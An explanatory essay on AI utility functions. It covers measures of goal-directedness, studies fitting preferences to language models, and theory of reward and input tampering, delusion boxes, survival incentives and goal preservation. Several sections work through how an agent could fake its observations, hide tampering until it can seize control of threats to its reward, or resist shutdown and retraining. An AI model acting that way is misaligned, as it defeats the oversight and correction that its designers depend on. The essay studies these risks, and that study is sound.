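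The one-line function is informative because it is much simpler than the behaviour, scores what happens in the warehouse instead of the robot's own moves, and predicts choices that nobody used to construct it. Scoring outcomes is not enough by itself, because the trivial function is also a utility function over outcomes if an "outcome" can include every move the robot makes.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the trivial function to argue that theorems about expected utility do not show that advanced AI will pursue goals. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts this argument but says it misses a connection between consistent preferences and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes one possible connection. Suppose a system sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones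 and sometimes fifteen. If it becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on valuing a red ball at twelve blue ones than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and gather balls more effectively. AI Impacts expects some pressure in this direction but does not know how strong it is, since the system would have to notice the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it, and be able to change its own preferences. How far a particular system has moved in this direction has to be measured.

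### A measure of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in saying that a system has goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

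In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The proposed utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. Assuming that it never made mistakes would be too strict, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these policies have the form

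P(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all actions).

When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets the cheese more reliably. The value that best predicts this mouse is β = ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8 for moving towards the cheese. MEG is the average logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a random guess:

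MEG = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably. Multiplying the utilities by 10 and adding 5 leaves the score unchanged, because a smaller β makes up for the larger numbers.

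A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time. A utility function that rewards finding cheese doesn't help predict its moves, so its score is 0. But if the utility function gives 1 for going left, the same mouse scores 0.69, even though this function is trivial because it only rewards what the mouse already does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher choose a set of target variables that leaves out the system's own actions. They warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

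When the goal is unknown, a computer can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a cliff along the top row. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and measured the MEG of the best policy each time. As the goal became easier to reach, the MEG for the true goal fell, because reaching it was weaker evidence of trying. The search still found a utility function with a high MEG, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it were pursuing only those. A high MEG therefore shows that some goal predicts the behaviour well in the conditions tested, but the designer may have had a broader goal in mind.

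### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

MEG requires running different policies in the system's environment, which is hard for a general-purpose language model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a simpler method on 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

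They assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the two means are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1 and both variances are 1, it picks the better one about 76% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit the observed choices.

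Unlike the trivial function, this fit can fail. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fit uses only two numbers per outcome, 1,000 in total, to predict preferences between pairs that the researchers held back. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. For the largest models, preferences were circular in less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each answer.

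The scale of these utilities comes from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale comes from gambles, so Mazeika and colleagues had to check separately whether the models valued a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. They fitted a utility to each lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with that average. The gap was smaller in larger models, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with the result of a future election. In 20 small scenarios, larger models also came closer to valuing each starting point by the outcomes it was likely to lead to.

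Mazeika and colleagues also asked language models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Simple statistical models could also predict an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activity, and they did so more accurately for larger language models. This is evidence beyond the choices themselves, though a network can contain information that doesn't guide its behavior.

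Mazeika and colleagues compared goods by fitting a curve, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, to the utility of N units of each good, then calculating how many units of one matched a given amount of another. One disturbing result was that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, but Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that models actively resist such changes.

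### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and government policies, such as "60 giant pandas are saved from dying". The fitted utilities predicted choices held back from the fitting with an average accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy for any model and topic was 0.889. The basic finding of Mazeika and colleagues therefore holds up well.

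Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. They told the model it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, report on a technical failure, or translation from Chinese. If its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a stated outcome. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

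An agent that maximised the fitted utilities would write better entries when offered prizes with higher utility, provided that it believed the offer and could improve its work. Over 8,400 pairs, the entries written for preferred outcomes did no better than chance, although other changes to the prompt did affect quality.

| Difference between the two prompts | Entry counted | Share of comparisons won |
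|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | Written for the high-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea for effort | Written after the plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | Written as "world-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Written for the harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The plea worked, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Larger gaps in utility between the two outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. Even when they could save 1,000 people, the models wrote no better than in a contest with no stated prize.

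The models might not have treated the sponsor's promise as real. The harmful outcomes made the entries worse, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the wording alone could have had this effect. They did not test the most advanced models, and they allow that preferences might guide behaviour in other settings. Their result is still strong evidence against treating the fitted numbers as a general-purpose goal, because the numbers predict which of two described outcomes a model will pick but, on this evidence, not how well it will write to bring one about.

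### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

If a utility function captures what a model values, it should also extend to slightly different outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, changing one feature at a time. They compared all seven versions, including the original, with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model that values the feature should always choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same unrelated outcome.

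Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed this test, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when the models compared two steps of the same sequence directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Their choices between steps and unrelated outcomes also broadly followed the order of the sequences, since the closest curve that never reversed direction accounted for about 93% of the variation.

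The test fails a whole sequence for a single small dip, so some failures could be noise. It would also pass a model that ignored the changes completely, because that model's choices would never dip. This may have helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate but whose choices hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top.

Larger models did not clearly do better. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models without reasoning, the smallest passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting them reason first raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Reasoning also helped Claude Opus 4.6 slightly, but GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The evidence that reasoning makes preferences more consistent therefore comes mostly from one family of models.

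### Putting preferences in dollars

Some programs ask a language model how much a person would pay for things and then choose on that person's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such answers are consistent with one another. They gave six models a description of what a user wanted and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In one question, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In another, they described two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

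Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $250 for another, and both cost $200. The second room would then have to be $50 cheaper to be as attractive as the first. If the model instead answers that a $20 discount would be enough, it still ranks the first room higher, but no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. They also let each item have any value, so a poor fit could not come from a wrong guess about what makes a hotel valuable. For all six models, the test rejected the hypothesis that dollar utilities of this kind could explain the answers. The typical error of the best fit was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. The table shows how often answers to the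 two kinds of question clearly conflicted about the size of a difference, and how often they clearly conflicted about which offer was better.

| Model | Different sizes | Opposite rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

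These answers concern a described user's preferences, so they are not direct evidence of what a model itself would choose. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers to compare them with, and people's stated prices shift with the wording of a question.

### Testing the axioms on finite data

Another approach is to test the axioms of rational choice directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews this work. Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in language models, but fewer when the models wrote longer reasoning. Chadwick and colleagues showed that others could exploit such inconsistencies with money pumps and Dutch books. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1.

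Some of the axioms cannot be tested on a finite list of choices, so Andrews recommends theorems designed for limited data. Afriat's theorem, from the 1960s, applies to a shopper who chooses goods within a budget. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and the shopper spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. The prices then swap, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and two loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. The two purchases suggest opposite preferences, so no utility function that values more of each good can explain both. Afriat proved that if a set of purchases contains no contradiction of this kind, including contradictions that span more than two purchases, a utility function of this type can explain them all.

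A common index measures how serious the contradictions are. In this example it is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if the comparison counts only baskets that cost less than 80% of the budget. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 similar tasks in 2023 and found averages above 0.997, better than people in comparable experiments. But each task involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and Andrews expects richer tests to be harder to pass. Another study in the review found that telling a model to play an expert, such as an economist, made its choices much less consistent. Andrews suggests testing a model within one role at a time, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

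Andrews proposes using these measures to train models as well as to test them, since nobody has to supply the right answers. But the measures don't determine which goal a model should have, so a model could pass every test with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

### Stable rankings with unstable sizes

These results seem to conflict mostly because the questions differ. A model's answers can rank options consistently even when the differences in value it assigns between them are inconsistent. Suppose a model values hotel X at $40 more than Y, Y at $30 more than Z, and X at $50 more than Z. The ranking is consistent, but the first two differences imply that X is worth $70 more than Z. A test that records only which hotel the model picks cannot detect this inconsistency.

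A ranking can also be accurate overall but wrong about close neighbours. Two outcomes drawn at random from a long list are usually far apart, so a model can order nearly all such pairs correctly and still confuse outcomes of similar value. A ladder consists of close neighbours, and the choices can dip at any of its six steps. If each step had the same independent chance of a dip, a chance of only about 8% would produce the average pass rate of 59.5%.

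An exchange rate between lives is the point at which a model would switch from one option to the other, so it depends on close comparisons, where choices are least reliable. The logarithmic curve makes the rate even more sensitive to errors. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. An error in Δb as large as a would multiply or divide the rate by about 2.7. The evidence that GPT-4o ranked some lives above others is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rate was ten to one.

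## What happens when an agent controls the inputs to its utility?

Researchers who fit utilities to a language model's answers use the numbers only to describe the model. An agent that instead uses a score to choose its actions may find ways to raise the score without achieving what its designer wanted. Intended utility is the score that expresses what the designer wants, whether or not any device computes it. Measured utility is the score that the agent's sensors and evaluation program produce.

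### Wrong rules, false evidence and altered rules

Misspecification means that a utility or reward function works as built but gives high scores to the wrong things. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a designer who wants a robot to explore and so rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns that turning in circles earns the most reward. Its sensors are accurate and the reward program runs as written, but the fault is in the designer's rule, which the robot can satisfy without exploring.

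Input tampering means that an agent raises its score by corrupting the information used to compute it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

Function tampering means changing the rule that computes the score, or the feedback that updates the rule. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable game-playing agent could use the bug to set its score directly. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might similarly write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

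Whether a failure counts as misspecification or input tampering depends partly on how one describes the rule. If the car's rule is "reward a GPS reading that matches the destination", the rule was wrong from the start. Everitt and colleagues accept that input tampering is a special way of gaming a flawed reward function. They call it tampering when the agent changes the relationship between the relevant facts and its readings beyond the range the designer intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this isn't tampering because the designer expects it. The distinction is useful because a better description of the goal fixes misspecification, but even a perfect description fails if the agent controls the evidence about whether it has reached the goal.

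The older word "wireheading" covers both kinds of tampering. It comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats kept pressing a bar that sent current to the reward centres of their brains, and so neglected to eat. Everitt and colleagues class the rats' self-stimulation as function tampering. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers a form of input tampering its closest analogue in machines.

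### A picture of a clean flat

Suppose the cleaning robot gets its score from a camera and software that judges how clean the flat looks. The robot can run its fast programme, which has an expected utility of 0.85, or it can cover the camera with a picture of a clean flat and go back to its dock. The designer gave "nothing done" a utility of 0.6.

| Option | Measured utility | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|
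| Run the fast programme | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cover the camera and do nothing | 1 | 0.6 |

A robot that values the camera's reading covers the camera, while one that values the state it predicts for the flat runs the fast programme, because 0.85 is more than 0.6. The two robots can have identical beliefs. Both predict that the flat will stay dirty behind the picture, so a better understanding of the world would not change the first robot's choice.

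More skill could make the robot behave worse. Suppose the picture fools the program with probability q, and otherwise the program rates the untouched flat at 0.6. Covering the camera then has an expected reading of q + 0.6(1 − q), which is higher than the 0.85 expected from cleaning when q is above 0.625. A robot that became good enough at making pictures to pass that threshold would therefore cover the camera instead of cleaning.

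If the robot also uses the camera to steer, it has a reason not to cover it, because it would no longer be able to see. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the agent and the reward function use different sensors. A designer who installs a separate camera to check the robot's work may therefore strengthen the robot's incentive to cover that camera.

Even with a shared sensor, the restraint can be too weak. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid world where an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area and loses reward for each rock. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and it can add fake diamonds to its view, which move with it like pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

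### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau put this problem into the mathematics of AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate. They divide the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which stands for any means the agent has of altering its own observations. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives

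o = d(oᵉ).

At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the function d. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. The inner environment receives no information about d, and the agent does not know in advance that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to assign the box the probability their arguments require.

They compare four agents that differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

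| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on future steps | Constant use of the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward received, from 0 to 1 | Equal for a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal, which can happen only once | Halves with each step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of steps | Yes |
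| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total starting probability of all environments that still fit its history | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead | No |

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the reward it expects per step if the box exists but it does not use it. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P × 1, even if it would earn nothing when there is no box. If it doesn't try, it expects at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, since no reward is above 1. It will therefore use the box once

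P > Pr + 1 − P

P(2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it earns 0.85, as the fast cleaning programme does, the threshold is 1/1.15, or about 0.87. Raising the reward for honest work delays the agent's use of the box but does not prevent it, because further exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1.

These thresholds are upper limits, and an agent might switch much earlier. The calculation assumes the worst outcome for an agent that tries to use a box that doesn't exist, and the best outcome for one that works honestly in a world without a box. But in this model the agent programs the box and acts on the inner environment at the same time, so it may lose nothing by trying. A robot that could hold up a picture with one arm while cleaning with the other would have a reason to do so if the probability of the trick working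 were above zero.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box to reach its goal sooner. If a faked sequence of n observations satisfies the goal and honest work takes m steps, the agent uses the box whenever P is above 2^(n − m), and may also do so at lower values. If one image of a clean flat is enough and cleaning takes ten steps, this bound is 2^(−9), or about 0.2%.

The prediction-seeking agent makes the box produce something simple, such as an endless string of zeros, and predicts it perfectly. A good predictor makes roughly −log₂ w errors before it identifies an environment whose starting probability is w. If all the environments with a box have a total probability of 1/8 and the true one has a probability of 2^(−100), the agent needs about 3 errors to conclude that there is a box, and it then stops exploring. It would need about 100 errors to learn what lies behind the box.

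The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. Its utility rises as it rules out environments, and it cannot learn which of the environments with a box it is in from observations it has written itself. With the same numbers, watching only the box's output leaves its utility at −1/8 or below, while studying the inner environment can raise it almost to 0. It might use the box occasionally, but constant use would stop it from learning.

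Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their argument for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. That is hard to accept for anyone who wants a job done, because a knowledge-seeking robot has no reason to clean a flat and might learn more by breaking the vase. A television showing random static would also attract it, because each unpredictable dot rules out about half of the programs that still fit its observations.

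### From reward to survival

The reward-seeking agent in this model loses nothing by using the box, because nothing can harm it. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. They compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

In the case the paper analyses, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. While the original code is running, the best policy is to have the box show a reward of 1. Under that policy, the reward is 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is how the survival agent scores itself. Both agents weight the future in the same way, so their best policies are the same.

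Once the cleaning robot has covered its camera with a picture of a clean flat, it scores 1 whether the flat is clean or dirty. Its score then depends only on whether someone takes the picture down or replaces its program. It might still clean a little if a dirty flat would make its owner suspicious.

The result depends on the simpleton setting the reward to 0. If the picture stayed up after the robot was replaced, and the robot's original utility function counted those later readings, the robot would have a reason to protect the picture but not its own code. The proof also covers only agents that already know their environment. Learning agents can develop odd habits. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that erases the survival agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops taking that action for good, so it would not find out if the action later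 became harmless.

The other agents face a harder trade-off. The reward-seeking agent can alter its reward and leave the rest of its observations accurate, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer watch for threats. Ring and Orseau think the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code to keep learning, but survival alone does not give it what it values.

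### The message and what it refers to

The delusion box shows what an agent does if its utility is the reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that rewards cannot teach an agent to value what the rewards stand for, because no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the sender.

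Michael Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He assumes away the difficulty of judging success by imagining a "magic box" whose display shows, from 0 to 1, how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its rewards, and two models fit everything it has seen:

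- The distal model holds that the reward equals the number on the display.
- The proximal model holds that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

The two models make different predictions only if something comes between the display and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the display shows 0.6. The reward will be 1, because the program gets its input from the camera's image. This refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent will try to control the camera's input.

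The test is worthwhile only if the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose the cleaning robot gives the proximal model a probability of 1%. Honest work earns 0.85 per step, covering the camera would earn 1 if the proximal model is right, and running the test means giving up one step of honest work. The expected gain from testing is 0.01 × 0.15, or 0.0015, for each later step, so it takes about 570 steps to make up the lost 0.85. The robot would therefore run the test if it planned 1,000 steps ahead, but not if it planned 100.

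Once an agent has learned how to get the maximum reward, it can improve its prospects only by making interruption less likely. Cohen says it would still act to reduce the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. People would try to switch off an agent they caught tampering, so he expects a sufficiently capable one to avoid detection until it could take control of whatever might threaten its reward. His interviewer suggests that the agent could more easily rewrite the reward value in its own memory. Cohen replies that this would bring the agent little reward if someone shut the computer down the next day.

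The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen discusses in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table gives them in plainer words, with his examples of how each might fail.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | Cohen thinks this unlikely for very capable agents |
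| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | A deliberately pessimistic agent, or one that stays close to imitating people |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal model | An agent that has only ever played chess, for which "winning brings reward" is far simpler |
| Testing the two models is cheap | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards, or that no longer receives any |
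| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends |
| A sufficiently capable agent can beat a less capable one when winning is possible | AI never becomes that capable |

The argument depends heavily on the third assumption. Cohen thinks that an agent working in the real world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. The interviewers ask whether people could teach the agent the difference by holding up false numbers during training and pressing a button to signal that these rewards don't count. Cohen answers that the agent could then believe that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which is slightly more complicated but fits all the data. He thinks it is worth studying whether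 designers could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never consider it.

The main criticism, made by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, is that trained agents don't optimise reward and need not care about it at all. On this view, training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded reward, much as a breeder selects dogs that perform well, and those dogs may know nothing about the selection. Proponents of this view also point out that people learn by reinforcement but don't spend their lives stimulating their brains' reward systems.

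Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out from the score what each game requires, so it has to form hypotheses about where the score comes from. He also argues that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because they have inborn drives such as sexual attraction.

The video games show that a capable agent needs to learn from reward, but not that it must value reward regardless of its source. A person playing a new game also uses the score to learn what counts as success, and may have no interest in points gained by cheating. Such a player and one who values points from any source would play the same way until they had a chance to cheat. Cohen's conclusion therefore follows for agents like AIXI, which by definition choose the action their model predicts will bring the most reward. Applying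 it to an agent produced by training also requires evidence that the agent chooses its actions this way.

An agent that stops receiving rewards, and knows it, cannot run the test. Cohen says it should then maximise the average of the two models' predictions, weighted by how probable it considers each model. Suppose the cleaning robot considers both models equally likely. Cleaning alone scores 0.85, and covering the camera alone scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Doing both scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925, so the robot cleans the flat and also holds up the picture. The designer gets her clean flat, but if the robot has misunderstood the task, it can no longer learn from new rewards.

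### Utility computed from a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes removing the signal from the definition of utility. He notes that he can care about his dogs while they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from this belief, not from what he currently sees. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about his dogs.

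His agent computes utility in two steps. It finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, taking into account how simple the model is. It then works out how probable each possible course of hidden events z is under that model, and averages their utilities:

u(h) = P(z₁ | h, q)·u(h, z₁) + P(z₂ | h, q)·u(h, z₂) + …

If the cleaning robot covers its camera, its history includes that action, so its model predicts that the camera will show a clean flat while the floor remains untouched. Utility depends on the floor, so the score is 0.6.

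Hibbard gives two small examples in which such an agent declines to falsify its observations. In the simpler one, the agent observes a switch that is either on or off. The switch is reset at random every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it is right at three steps out of four and half the time at the other, for an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. It can also replace its observations with whatever it likes, but it keeps watching because it would otherwise lose track of the switch and its long-run average would fall to 0.5.

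In his other example, the agent has to match a variable it never sees directly. It can infer this variable from two that it does see, because all three move through a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. If the agent falsified its observations, it would miss the disruptions and its guesses would get worse.

In both examples the agent avoids the box because it needs accurate information to choose its next action. Hibbard acknowledges that this incentive can vanish. If the world is deterministic and the agent has learned exactly how it works, it learns nothing from further observations and stops valuing them. It would gain nothing from falsifying them either, which is still a clear improvement on the reward-seeking agent. However, the examples are not a general proof.

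The greater difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. She can only describe what she cares about and rely on a program to find the matching part of the model later. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when "John Smith is healthy". The description may match nothing in the model, or several things. If a designer specified "clean flat" with a thousand photographs, the best match in the robot's model could be "the camera shows a clean flat". The examples that define the goal would then have the same ambiguity that Cohen describes.

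In his 2013 note, Hibbard accepts that his method needs an accurate model, but says that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This answers the worry about false beliefs well, but it doesn't help with a model that predicts everything correctly but has no part that corresponds to what the designer meant.

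### Scoring the history or the beliefs

Another approach keeps reward but computes it from every action and observation so far, rather than only the latest observation. This history-based reward can depend on which policy the agent has been following. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward can avoid input tampering by rewarding the agent only while it follows that policy. In their diamond world, the agent would get reward for going one step up, one step right and then stopping. It would stop getting reward if it visited the square that adds fake diamonds.

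Everitt and colleagues concede that this is seldom practical, since a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly. The designer wants a function that recognises a completed task in any history, including histories in which the agent has affected its own observations. She could deduct points when the robot brings a picture near its camera, but she would have to think of every such trick in advance. A history-based function also doesn't protect against function tampering, because once the agent has installed a new function, the old one can't lower its score.

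Belief-based rewards, which Everitt and colleagues develop from Hibbard's proposal, are computed from the agent's belief state instead of the camera image. An agent that plans with a predictive model keeps a belief state, a set of numbers that contains what it needs from its history to predict future observations. In the diamond world, the agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any fakes, and it can later clear its view by adding one fake too many. To predict what it would then see, it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, and a suitable reward function can use that information.

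This works only if the belief state contains the relevant facts. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent dirt on the floor only if the dirt could affect some future observation. If the robot permanently glued a picture over its camera, the dirt would not affect any later image, and the model could stop representing it without predicting any worse. The reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may earn reward by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets.

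In his essay, Cohen dismisses this remedy as unworkable in general because he says it requires a known environment and therefore a perfect handwritten model of the world. That seems too strong, because Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its predictive model. But someone still has to connect the learned beliefs to the intended task, and if the agent learns this connection from reward data as well, it again has to choose between the distal and proximal models.

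### When the model's concepts change

Even a correct connection can become incorrect when the agent learns more. Everitt and colleagues give a numerical example that also fits the cleaning robot. Suppose the robot's belief state is a pair of numbers, first its probability that the flat is clean and then its probability that the flat is dirty. The reward equals the first number, so a robot that is 90% sure the flat is clean has the belief state (0.9, 0.1) and receives a reward of 0.9.

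After more training, the model might store the same two probabilities in the opposite order, while the flat, the robot's beliefs about it and the reward function all stay the same. A robot that is 90% sure the flat is clean then has the belief state (0.1, 0.9) and earns a reward of 0.1. It now earns more for believing that the flat is dirty, and the surest way to believe this is to make a mess.

A programmer who noticed the swap could correct it by reading the second number instead. Other changes are harder to correct. The robot's early model might have a single variable for "things on the floor", and the designer might connect her utility function to it because the flat contained only rubbish at the time. A more detailed model might distinguish rubbish from toys, shoes and a sleeping cat. The old variable could then be replaced in several ways, and the data from the first flat do not show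 which one she meant. Hibbard expects agents to keep learning and accepts that the match between a description and the model may change as they do.

Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of building an agent whose model may change. One agent takes into account that its later choices will depend on its later model. If it expects a new model to lead to choices that its present model and reward function rate as worse, it may have a reason to keep the old model and so resist learning. The other agent plans as if its present model will always guide its choices, so it has no reason to influence its later model. The designer can retrain this second agent freely, but must check after every change that the reward function still interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

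## Would an agent change its own utility function?

A robot that covers its camera with a picture doesn't change the rule that computes its score. If it can edit its own program, it could also replace that rule with one that gives every outcome the highest possible score. Whether it would want to depends largely on whether it judges the change by the old rule or the new one.

### The argument for protecting goals

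Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system will try to protect its utility function. An agent uses its current goals to decide whether to change them. If an arsonist suggests that a book-loving agent adopt the goal of burning books, the agent can predict that it would burn books after the change. That outcome is terrible by its current goals, so it refuses.

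Omohundro expects such systems to want to change many other things about themselves. A faster algorithm improves every later decision, so it helps with nearly any goal. But a mistake that slightly altered the goal would also affect every later decision, so the agent should study its own workings closely before editing them. If its programmers left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, the agent should also write it explicitly, because later versions will need to know what to preserve.

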